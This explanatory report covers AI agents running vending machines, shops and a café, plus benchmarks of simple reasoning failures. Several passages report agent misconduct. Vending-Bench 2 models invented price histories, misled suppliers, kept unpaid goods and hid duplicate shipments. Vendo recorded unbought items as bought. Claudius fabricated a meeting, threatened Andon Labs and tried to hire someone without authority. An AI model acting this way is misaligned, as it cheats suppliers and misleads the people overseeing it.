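On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver their orders. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security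 team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. After that it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

Andon Labs' other agents did no better. The company wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

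### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a larger and more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item, a proper web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its new instructions were to research costs and delivery times before quoting either. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London.

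Claudius also began working with two other agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and approved financial decisions.

A chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The best-selling custom product, a stress ball, had a margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and said the quarter's revenue had reached $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. Cash gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

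After Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, replacing some of the discounts and giveaways. Cash and Claudius also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

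Employees could still lead both agents into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash approved it enthusiastically, even though a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee got Claudius to accept, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one option. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive.

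Anthropic then lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### What the new tools contributed

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so its results don't show how much each one helped. It considers the enforced procedures among the most useful changes, and some of the improvements are easy to trace to them. An agent that can see what it paid for a tungsten cube is less likely to sell it at a loss by accident, whichever model it runs on, and one that collects payment first can't order goods for a customer who never pays. The cubes also became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

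The better model probably helped Claudius use its tools and follow the procedures. Anthropic could have measured how much it helped only by running the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old tools, with similar customers.

### Vending-Bench, the simulated shop

A simulation can hold the tools constant while the model changes. Backlund and Petersson, the two founders of Andon Labs, built one before Project Vend and described it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They wanted tasks that are easy individually but must be done consistently for months, unlike the hard single tasks in METR's suite.

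The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers through a search engine and orders by email, and another program writes the suppliers' replies. A second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. The first agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes outside that window. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

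A formula simulated the customers. Each product had a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which determined how far sales fell when the price rose. If a drink normally sold ten cans a day and its elasticity was −2, raising the price by 10% cut sales by about 20%, to eight cans. The program then adjusted for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and added random noise. The final score was the agent's net worth, which counted its cash, the money still in the machine and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

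Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after a single five-hour session. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing and finished with $476.

In that run, Claude assumed that an order had arrived because the expected date had come, tried to stock the machine too early and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Claude declared the business closed. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported the charges, $24 in total, to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models failed after the same misunderstanding. o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly angry legal threats and finally gave him one second to pay.

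A full memory does not seem to explain these collapses. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled. Across nine models, the average day the memory filled was almost uncorrelated with the average day sales stopped, though nine averages are not much data. GPT-4o mini also did worse when the researchers gave it a longer memory.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and scores only the bank balance at the end. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. These were the highest scores in late September 2026, from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and a post on newer models, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

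| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

On average, the leading models now turn $500 into many times that amount. Each average comes from five or six runs, and Opus 5's has a margin of about $2,100 either way on the leaderboard, so small differences mean little. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's score, but it calculated that figure rather than measuring it with a human player.

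A high balance doesn't necessarily mean good management either. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. *AutoVend* (2026), a later simulation of vending sites, makes the more general point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

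### Andon Market

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, on an expensive street in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a debit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It hired painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the stock.

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna's essay *On Running a Real Business* reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. But a *New York Times* reporter visited that month, and the resulting article, reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), describes far too many candles and a loss of $13,000 by then. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It had also muddled the work schedule so badly that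 the shop closed for three days.

Luna told a local television station that it could be profitable in three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. If Luna meant $500 in sales, the estimate was too low. Rent is about $250 a day and one eight-hour shift at $22 an hour is $176, which leaves about $74 for everything else, including the cost of the goods sold.

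Actual sales were much lower. After five months the shop had taken about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The Claude model had cost about $20,000. By those figures, Luna's account paid out about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent and the model's fees would use up nearly all of that, so Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of the wages and other costs separately. The shop's true loss was therefore probably well above $40,000.

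Luna, an AI store manager, was pleasant to work for. It granted time off generously and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he still called Luna a "decent manager".

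### Snacks and cafés

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the operator, thinks the difficulty depends on the business. He said in June 2026 that the office vending machine had improved so much in a year that he doubted people could do much better, but that shops and cafés were messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports his comments, also describes a test by about 25 *Fortune* journalists. They asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference and then tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, doing better than Claudius had with the vote. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived just in time.

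Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had trouble with more basic judgements. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026). In November the café was still losing money, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food because pastries had gone to waste in the summer. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball, and lunchtime customers walked out.

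### Was the set-up to blame?

Anthropic argued after the first phase that many of Claudius's failures came from missing tools and weak instructions, and the second phase largely supported this for pricing. Some of Andon Market's problems also began with its founders, who chose the expensive lease and left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices over a telephone. Even a very good manager might have lost money under those conditions.

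The set-up does not explain other failures well. Vending-Bench's one human player used the same tools as the models, had no prior knowledge of the task, and did not break down over a late delivery. Claudius understood why the staff discount made no sense but later brought it back. Mona had the waste figures but apparently ignored the sales it would lose with an empty counter, though its tools did not prevent it from considering them.

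Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model with this habit can still do well on exams, which never require it to refuse a customer. The habit can change, since the models in Vending-Bench 2 cheated their suppliers when told to make as much money as possible. Petersson has noted that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests. A good shopkeeper has to be firm with customers and honest with suppliers, and stricter instructions may make a model firmer but less honest.

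Even where procedures solved the problem, people had to work out which ones were needed. Anthropic's staff watched Claudius lose money on cubes and then told it to check costs first, whereas most shopkeepers would have started checking on their own after the first bad batch.

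## Which easy text problems were fixed, and which still go wrong?

Running a shop requires a model to do many things at once, so it is hard to tell which weakness caused a particular loss. Short text problems are easier to study because a researcher can change one word or number and ask again. Several became famous because leading models failed to solve them even though most people could.

### Counting letters

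A model processes "strawberry" as three tokens, one of which is "berry". To count the r's immediately, it must have learned that "berry" contains two and the other tokens contain one between them, which is hard to learn because ordinary text rarely spells tokens out. If the model first writes the word one letter at a time, each letter becomes its own token and the r's are easy to count.

Reasoning-trained models tend to reason before answering without being asked, so letter counting should have improved for the reason Xu and Ma's tests suggested. Models are still weak at it when they answer without reasoning. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users posted conversations in which it kept saying that "blueberry" has three b's. ChatGPT was sending easy-looking questions to a faster model, so this one probably got little reasoning.

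Long inputs are a separate difficulty. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had three reasoning models reverse lists, a task as mechanical as counting letters. The models became less accurate as the lists grew.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models what they call the Alice in Wonderland problem: "Alice has three brothers and four sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, and the number of brothers doesn't matter. They changed only the two numbers and ran each version at least 30 times. A model that can solve this kind of problem should do about equally well on every version.

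GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another version with different numbers. Averaged over all versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other chat models scored below 40%, and some never got it right. The wrong answers often came with confident explanations. Majority voting would not have helped on the difficult versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

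The researchers then kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original problem. Models did well on these questions regardless of the numbers, so they could read the sentence, add, and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they failed to combine these steps.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved the original version nearly every time but did badly on a close variant with both an Alice and a Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. They produced the same pattern by training a small Llama model on the problem, so leakage could explain Claude's result, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

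To reduce this risk, they tested reasoning models on less exposed versions, including one about friends instead of siblings. Some of the results, next to scores on the AIME 2024 contest, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary models, which averaged below 20% on the friends problem and two harder ones. But R1's success depended heavily on which numbers appeared in the problem, and the last model in the table solved most of the contest problems but almost none of the easy ones. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with little variation, though nobody outside the company knows what was in their training data.

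The best model in the table, s1.1-32B, was fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from writing out the reasoning, however the model learned to do it. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the original problem is now too well known to be a fair test of later models.

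### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

In a well-known puzzle, a man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* changes the puzzle so that the boat holds all three. The man now needs only one crossing, but two leading reasoning models of the time gave the standard seven-crossing solution. One model's answer included the assumption that the boat had room for only one item, described as "the usual constraint".

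The puzzle comes from SIMPLE, a set of 225 questions that Salesforce expects at least one in ten high-school students to solve, and usually many more. Salesforce tested older and newer models and found that reasoning models improved performance by about 30%. Salesforce suggests that these models benefit from being able to check their work before answering.

Another question asks where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, and the answer is "on the calendar". It reverses a familiar riddle, which asks where Christmas comes before Thanksgiving and has the answer "in the dictionary". OpenAI's o3-mini noticed during 34 seconds of reasoning that C comes before T, but still answered "in the dictionary". On a higher reasoning setting, it took 49 seconds and answered correctly. One pair of runs can't establish that the extra time made the difference, but the first run shows that a model can find the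 flaw in a stock answer and still give it.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has the longest public record on questions of this kind. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times, according to Epoch AI. The questions cover space and time, social situations and deliberate tricks. One published example asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan a few minutes after someone puts them there. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the numbers in the question make it look like an arithmetic problem.

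In September 2024 Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who created SimpleBench, wrote that people could score over 90% on it while leading models scored less than 50%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview was in first place with 76.4%, and by the end of June 2026 Claude Fable was in first place with 81.9%. The website Tabbit reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6%.

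The last score, 86.6%, is slightly above the human baseline of 83.7%. That baseline comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions, so a difference of three points means little. The doubling of model scores in two years is much better evidence of progress. Philip keeps nearly all the questions private, so models probably didn't learn the answers from the web. Even at 86.6%, a model gets the equivalent of about 29 of the 213 questions wrong.

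### "The Illusion of Thinking"

All of these problems are short. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a study of what happens when an easy kind of problem gets longer, and it became the most disputed paper on reasoning models that year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, avoided maths exams, whose questions may be in the training data, and used four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time:

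- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc moves at a time, and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
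- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks to match a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. They took 25 samples at each size.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles of increasing size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero.

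Two further results made the paper famous. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

### How long the Hanoi answers are

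To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

The table gives the number of moves, the tokens needed to list them at about ten per move, and the chance of a faultless list if each move is independently right 99% or 99.9% of the time:

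| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Faultless at 99% per move | Faultless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. A small, constant error rate would also look like a collapse on a chart of accuracy against the number of discs.

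### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the long answers did not fit within the models' output limits. By Lawsen's ten-token estimate, used in the table, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the answer at 12 discs but not at 13. The objection is therefore right about the largest puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues later dropped. It cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the answer takes up about 4% of the limit.

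Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 moves with ten. If a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it listed would still be correct.

Later tests are also evidence against the output-limit explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the task with up to eight discs, and none of the models' answers were cut off.

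Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran few trials, and the models may have recalled the program because it is a textbook exercise, but the result still shows that they know the method. Shojaee and colleagues object that using tools reveals little about whether a model can follow the steps itself. For someone who just wants the puzzle solved, the program is the better answer.

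Lawsen's other criticism, that some of the River Crossing tests were impossible, was correct. These tests had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the models scored zero for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but pointed out that their models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble taking three pairs across in a boat for two. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires only a simple loop where two pairs cross and one pair comes back, for a total of 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there are few valid solutions and no such loop. So the failure with three pairs was specific to the earlier models, but even a stronger model had difficulty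 when it had to search for a solution instead of repeating a routine.

### Small errors or failed reasoning?

Raju and Netrapalli think the Hanoi collapse comes from small errors that add up. They asked models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, shuffled the disc labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for working out each move. The model finds which disc to move by writing the move number in binary and locating the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Following this rule takes almost no planning, but accuracy still collapsed.

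Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention is slightly imprecise, and the errors add up over a long text until the model writes a wrong token. For a task of length c, they predict an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, this simplifies to

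a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r at 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. Accuracy drops steeply even though the model's method stays the same.

The formula fitted most results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model use a specific method. The researchers also had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number when multiplying, which should make it easier to attend to the right digit. Flash then did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This improvement is what their explanation predicts, although the formula's good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

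Shojaee and colleagues had already ruled out random token selection as the cause of the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's account, in which the errors arise inside the model before it picks a token.

The collapse persists in more recent models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested a group of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than half once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, which gives a sudden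 drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips.

If small slips are the problem, catching them early should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the task into tiny steps, gave each to separate model calls, chose each move by vote, and made no mistakes. This is strong evidence that models can carry out the puzzle's steps, but people had to design how the task was split. This method also doesn't help with River Crossing, where the difficulty is finding the steps.

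### Invented facts

A model that has not learned a person's birthday can still make one up in an ordinary sentence. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. They are the clearest case of fluency without competence, because the wording doesn't show whether the date was learned in training or invented.

Early reasoning training did not reliably reduce false answers. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini includes results on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. The older o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

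*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, even when the question is someone's birthday and the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The verifiable rewards used to train reasoning models usually have the same form, so they can also teach a model to guess.

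The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to base the penalty for mistakes on that threshold. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, and below that the model scores better by saying it doesn't know.

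In 2025, OpenAI reported results for two models on SimpleQA, another factual test. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy, the usual score, o4-mini was slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. This shows that a developer can greatly reduce invented answers without making the model know more. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult and the models had no web search, so people would see far fewer errors in everyday use. Neither this comparison nor the previous one covers the models of 2026.

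## How often do current models get easy questions right every time?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best of 18 models sometimes fail questions they usually get right. The paper used a test of the same name, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test measures whether a model gets the same questions right on every attempt, which an average score such as SimpleBench's can't reveal.

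### How Google DeepMind built the test

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the prompts into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, adding up money or obeying an instruction that goes against the model's usual way of answering. They then wrote new questions, called seeds. Each seed had to meet three conditions:

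- It tested only one of the abilities.
- At least one of five models available at the time got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- It was simple to explain and easy to solve without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

This work produced 321 seeds, of which 136 are in the final test. Each seed has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Together they make 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. Of these, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only.

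One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search, code or a harness.

### What family pass^4 measures

The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four attempts, so all 16 answers must be right.

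The models answered each prompt six times rather than four, so the score has to be an estimate. The usual method is to calculate what share of the 15 possible sets of four answers are all correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five sets exclude it, so a model with one wrong answer on one prompt and none on the other three earns 5/15, or a third, for the family. The published scores look like averages of this kind, since the top score, 92.4%, would be 125.7 of the 136 families, which isn't a whole number.

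The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts (pass@1). All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the share of families a model solves at least once in four attempts. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, the share a model solves on all four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models solved about 99% of the families at least once but scored only 18.6% on family pass^4.

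With only 136 families, small differences between models may be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the set of families at random 10,000 times and recalculating the scores, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Simple sampling theory suggests a margin of up to about four or five points either way for Astra and somewhat more for models with lower scores.

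### Why the scores are higher than independent errors would give

If every answer had the same 98% chance of being right, whatever the question, a model would get 16 in a row right with probability

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

Astra's measured score was 92.4%. Its pass@1 of 97.8% would give only 70% if its errors were independent, but its wrong answers fell mostly in the same few families.

Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. It gave 16 answers for each of 136 families, or 2,176 in total, and at 97.8% accuracy about 48 of them were wrong. If those mistakes had been scattered at random, about 41 families would have contained at least one. Astra's score implies that only about ten did, with an average of between four and five wrong answers out of 16 in each.

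Rojas warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps, but this assumes that its errors are independent. If they cluster in certain steps, the model could complete long tasks without those steps nearly every time, but often fail a short task that includes one.

Clustered errors are also sometimes easier to catch. In the families that Astra failed, about 70% of its answers were still right on average, so majority voting would probably fix many of these errors, though it could not help with the hard versions of the Alice problem.

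### Pictures and extra reasoning

Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31%, and miscounting objects another 23%.

Some of this imbalance comes from the test itself, because 58% of the prompts contain a picture. But prompts with pictures were still harder. Their error rate would be about twice that of text-only prompts even if every other kind of mistake came from text-only prompts, and the ratio would be higher if some of those mistakes also involved pictures.

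Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer before answering raised scores much more on text and symbolic tasks, such as changing a string of characters according to a rule, than on visual ones. This matches the results on letter counting. Longer reasoning helps less when the model has misread the picture.

A separate Scale Labs test of 522 questions about images and video gave a similar result. According to the Russian-language article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), vision caused 94% of the errors, and giving models more computation for reasoning did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

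### How fair is the test?

Astra scored 92.4%, but Kelly and colleagues picked the questions partly because models had failed them. Astra would probably score higher on a random sample of everyday questions.

The filter was not very strict, though. Five models tried each seed four times, and one mistake in those 20 attempts was enough for the seed to pass. If every model had a 98% chance of getting a question right each time, the question would still have passed about a third of the time. So the test can contain many questions that models nearly always answer correctly.

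The human comparison is weaker than the test's name suggests. The four human raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. At least three of them answered each seed correctly, so the average implies that exactly one of them was wrong on about 37% of the seeds. Some of the raters may have been careless.

Those human scores are for one attempt at each seed, so they can't be compared with family pass^4. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would mean a 21% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. People's errors surely cluster too, since someone who has understood a question would normally keep getting it right, but testing that would require the same people to answer all the variants several times. The exam is good evidence that models are inconsistent on simple questions, but much weaker evidence that people are more consistent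 on them.

Mistakes in the answer key probably explain few of the top five models' remaining failures, because these models solved every family at least once and so were able to produce the expected answers. An ambiguous question could still lead a model to give different answers on different attempts.

Google DeepMind created the ranking and also competes in it. The result doesn't look like favouritism, since OpenAI's model came first and Google's flagship was well behind. The choice of models used to filter the seeds may even have helped OpenAI. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so the filter was more likely to keep questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models. A more lasting concern is that 432 of the prompts are private, which stops other developers from training on them but means outsiders can inspect only the 112 public ones.

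Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made "significant progress" on the test over the previous six months. Kelly and colleagues chose the seed questions in May and June 2026, at the start of that period, using the mistakes of models available then. This puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones, so the progress looks larger than it would on questions chosen another way. The gain is probably still real, because a model that scores 92.4% on family pass^4 fails few of the easy questions.

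Google is running a competition until 15 December for new everyday questions that models still get wrong. If it adds them to the test, future scores may fall even if the models do not get worse.

### Everyday errands

One blogger, thezvi, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Humanity's First Exam would be unlikely to detect this weakness, because its questions are short and precise and leave little doubt about what the user wants.

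*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, on errands that take more interpretation. Developers wrote its 100 tasks based on the most common topics in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task usually comes with well over a hundred files, such as emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. Some are out of date, and some are phishing emails.

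In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Another has two branches, and the available booking is at the more distant one. The user also wants the agent to name the files that settled the budget and timing.

The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, except that one model did not run in one harness. They used three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level, for a total of 53,100 runs. For most tasks, another model checked each run against a list of typically seven or eight requirements, and a run passed only if it met all of them. An agent that meets each of eight requirements 94% of the time, independently, would pass only 61% of its runs.

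| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all combinations of model and harness | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| Astra's single-attempt rate, if every attempt were independent | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

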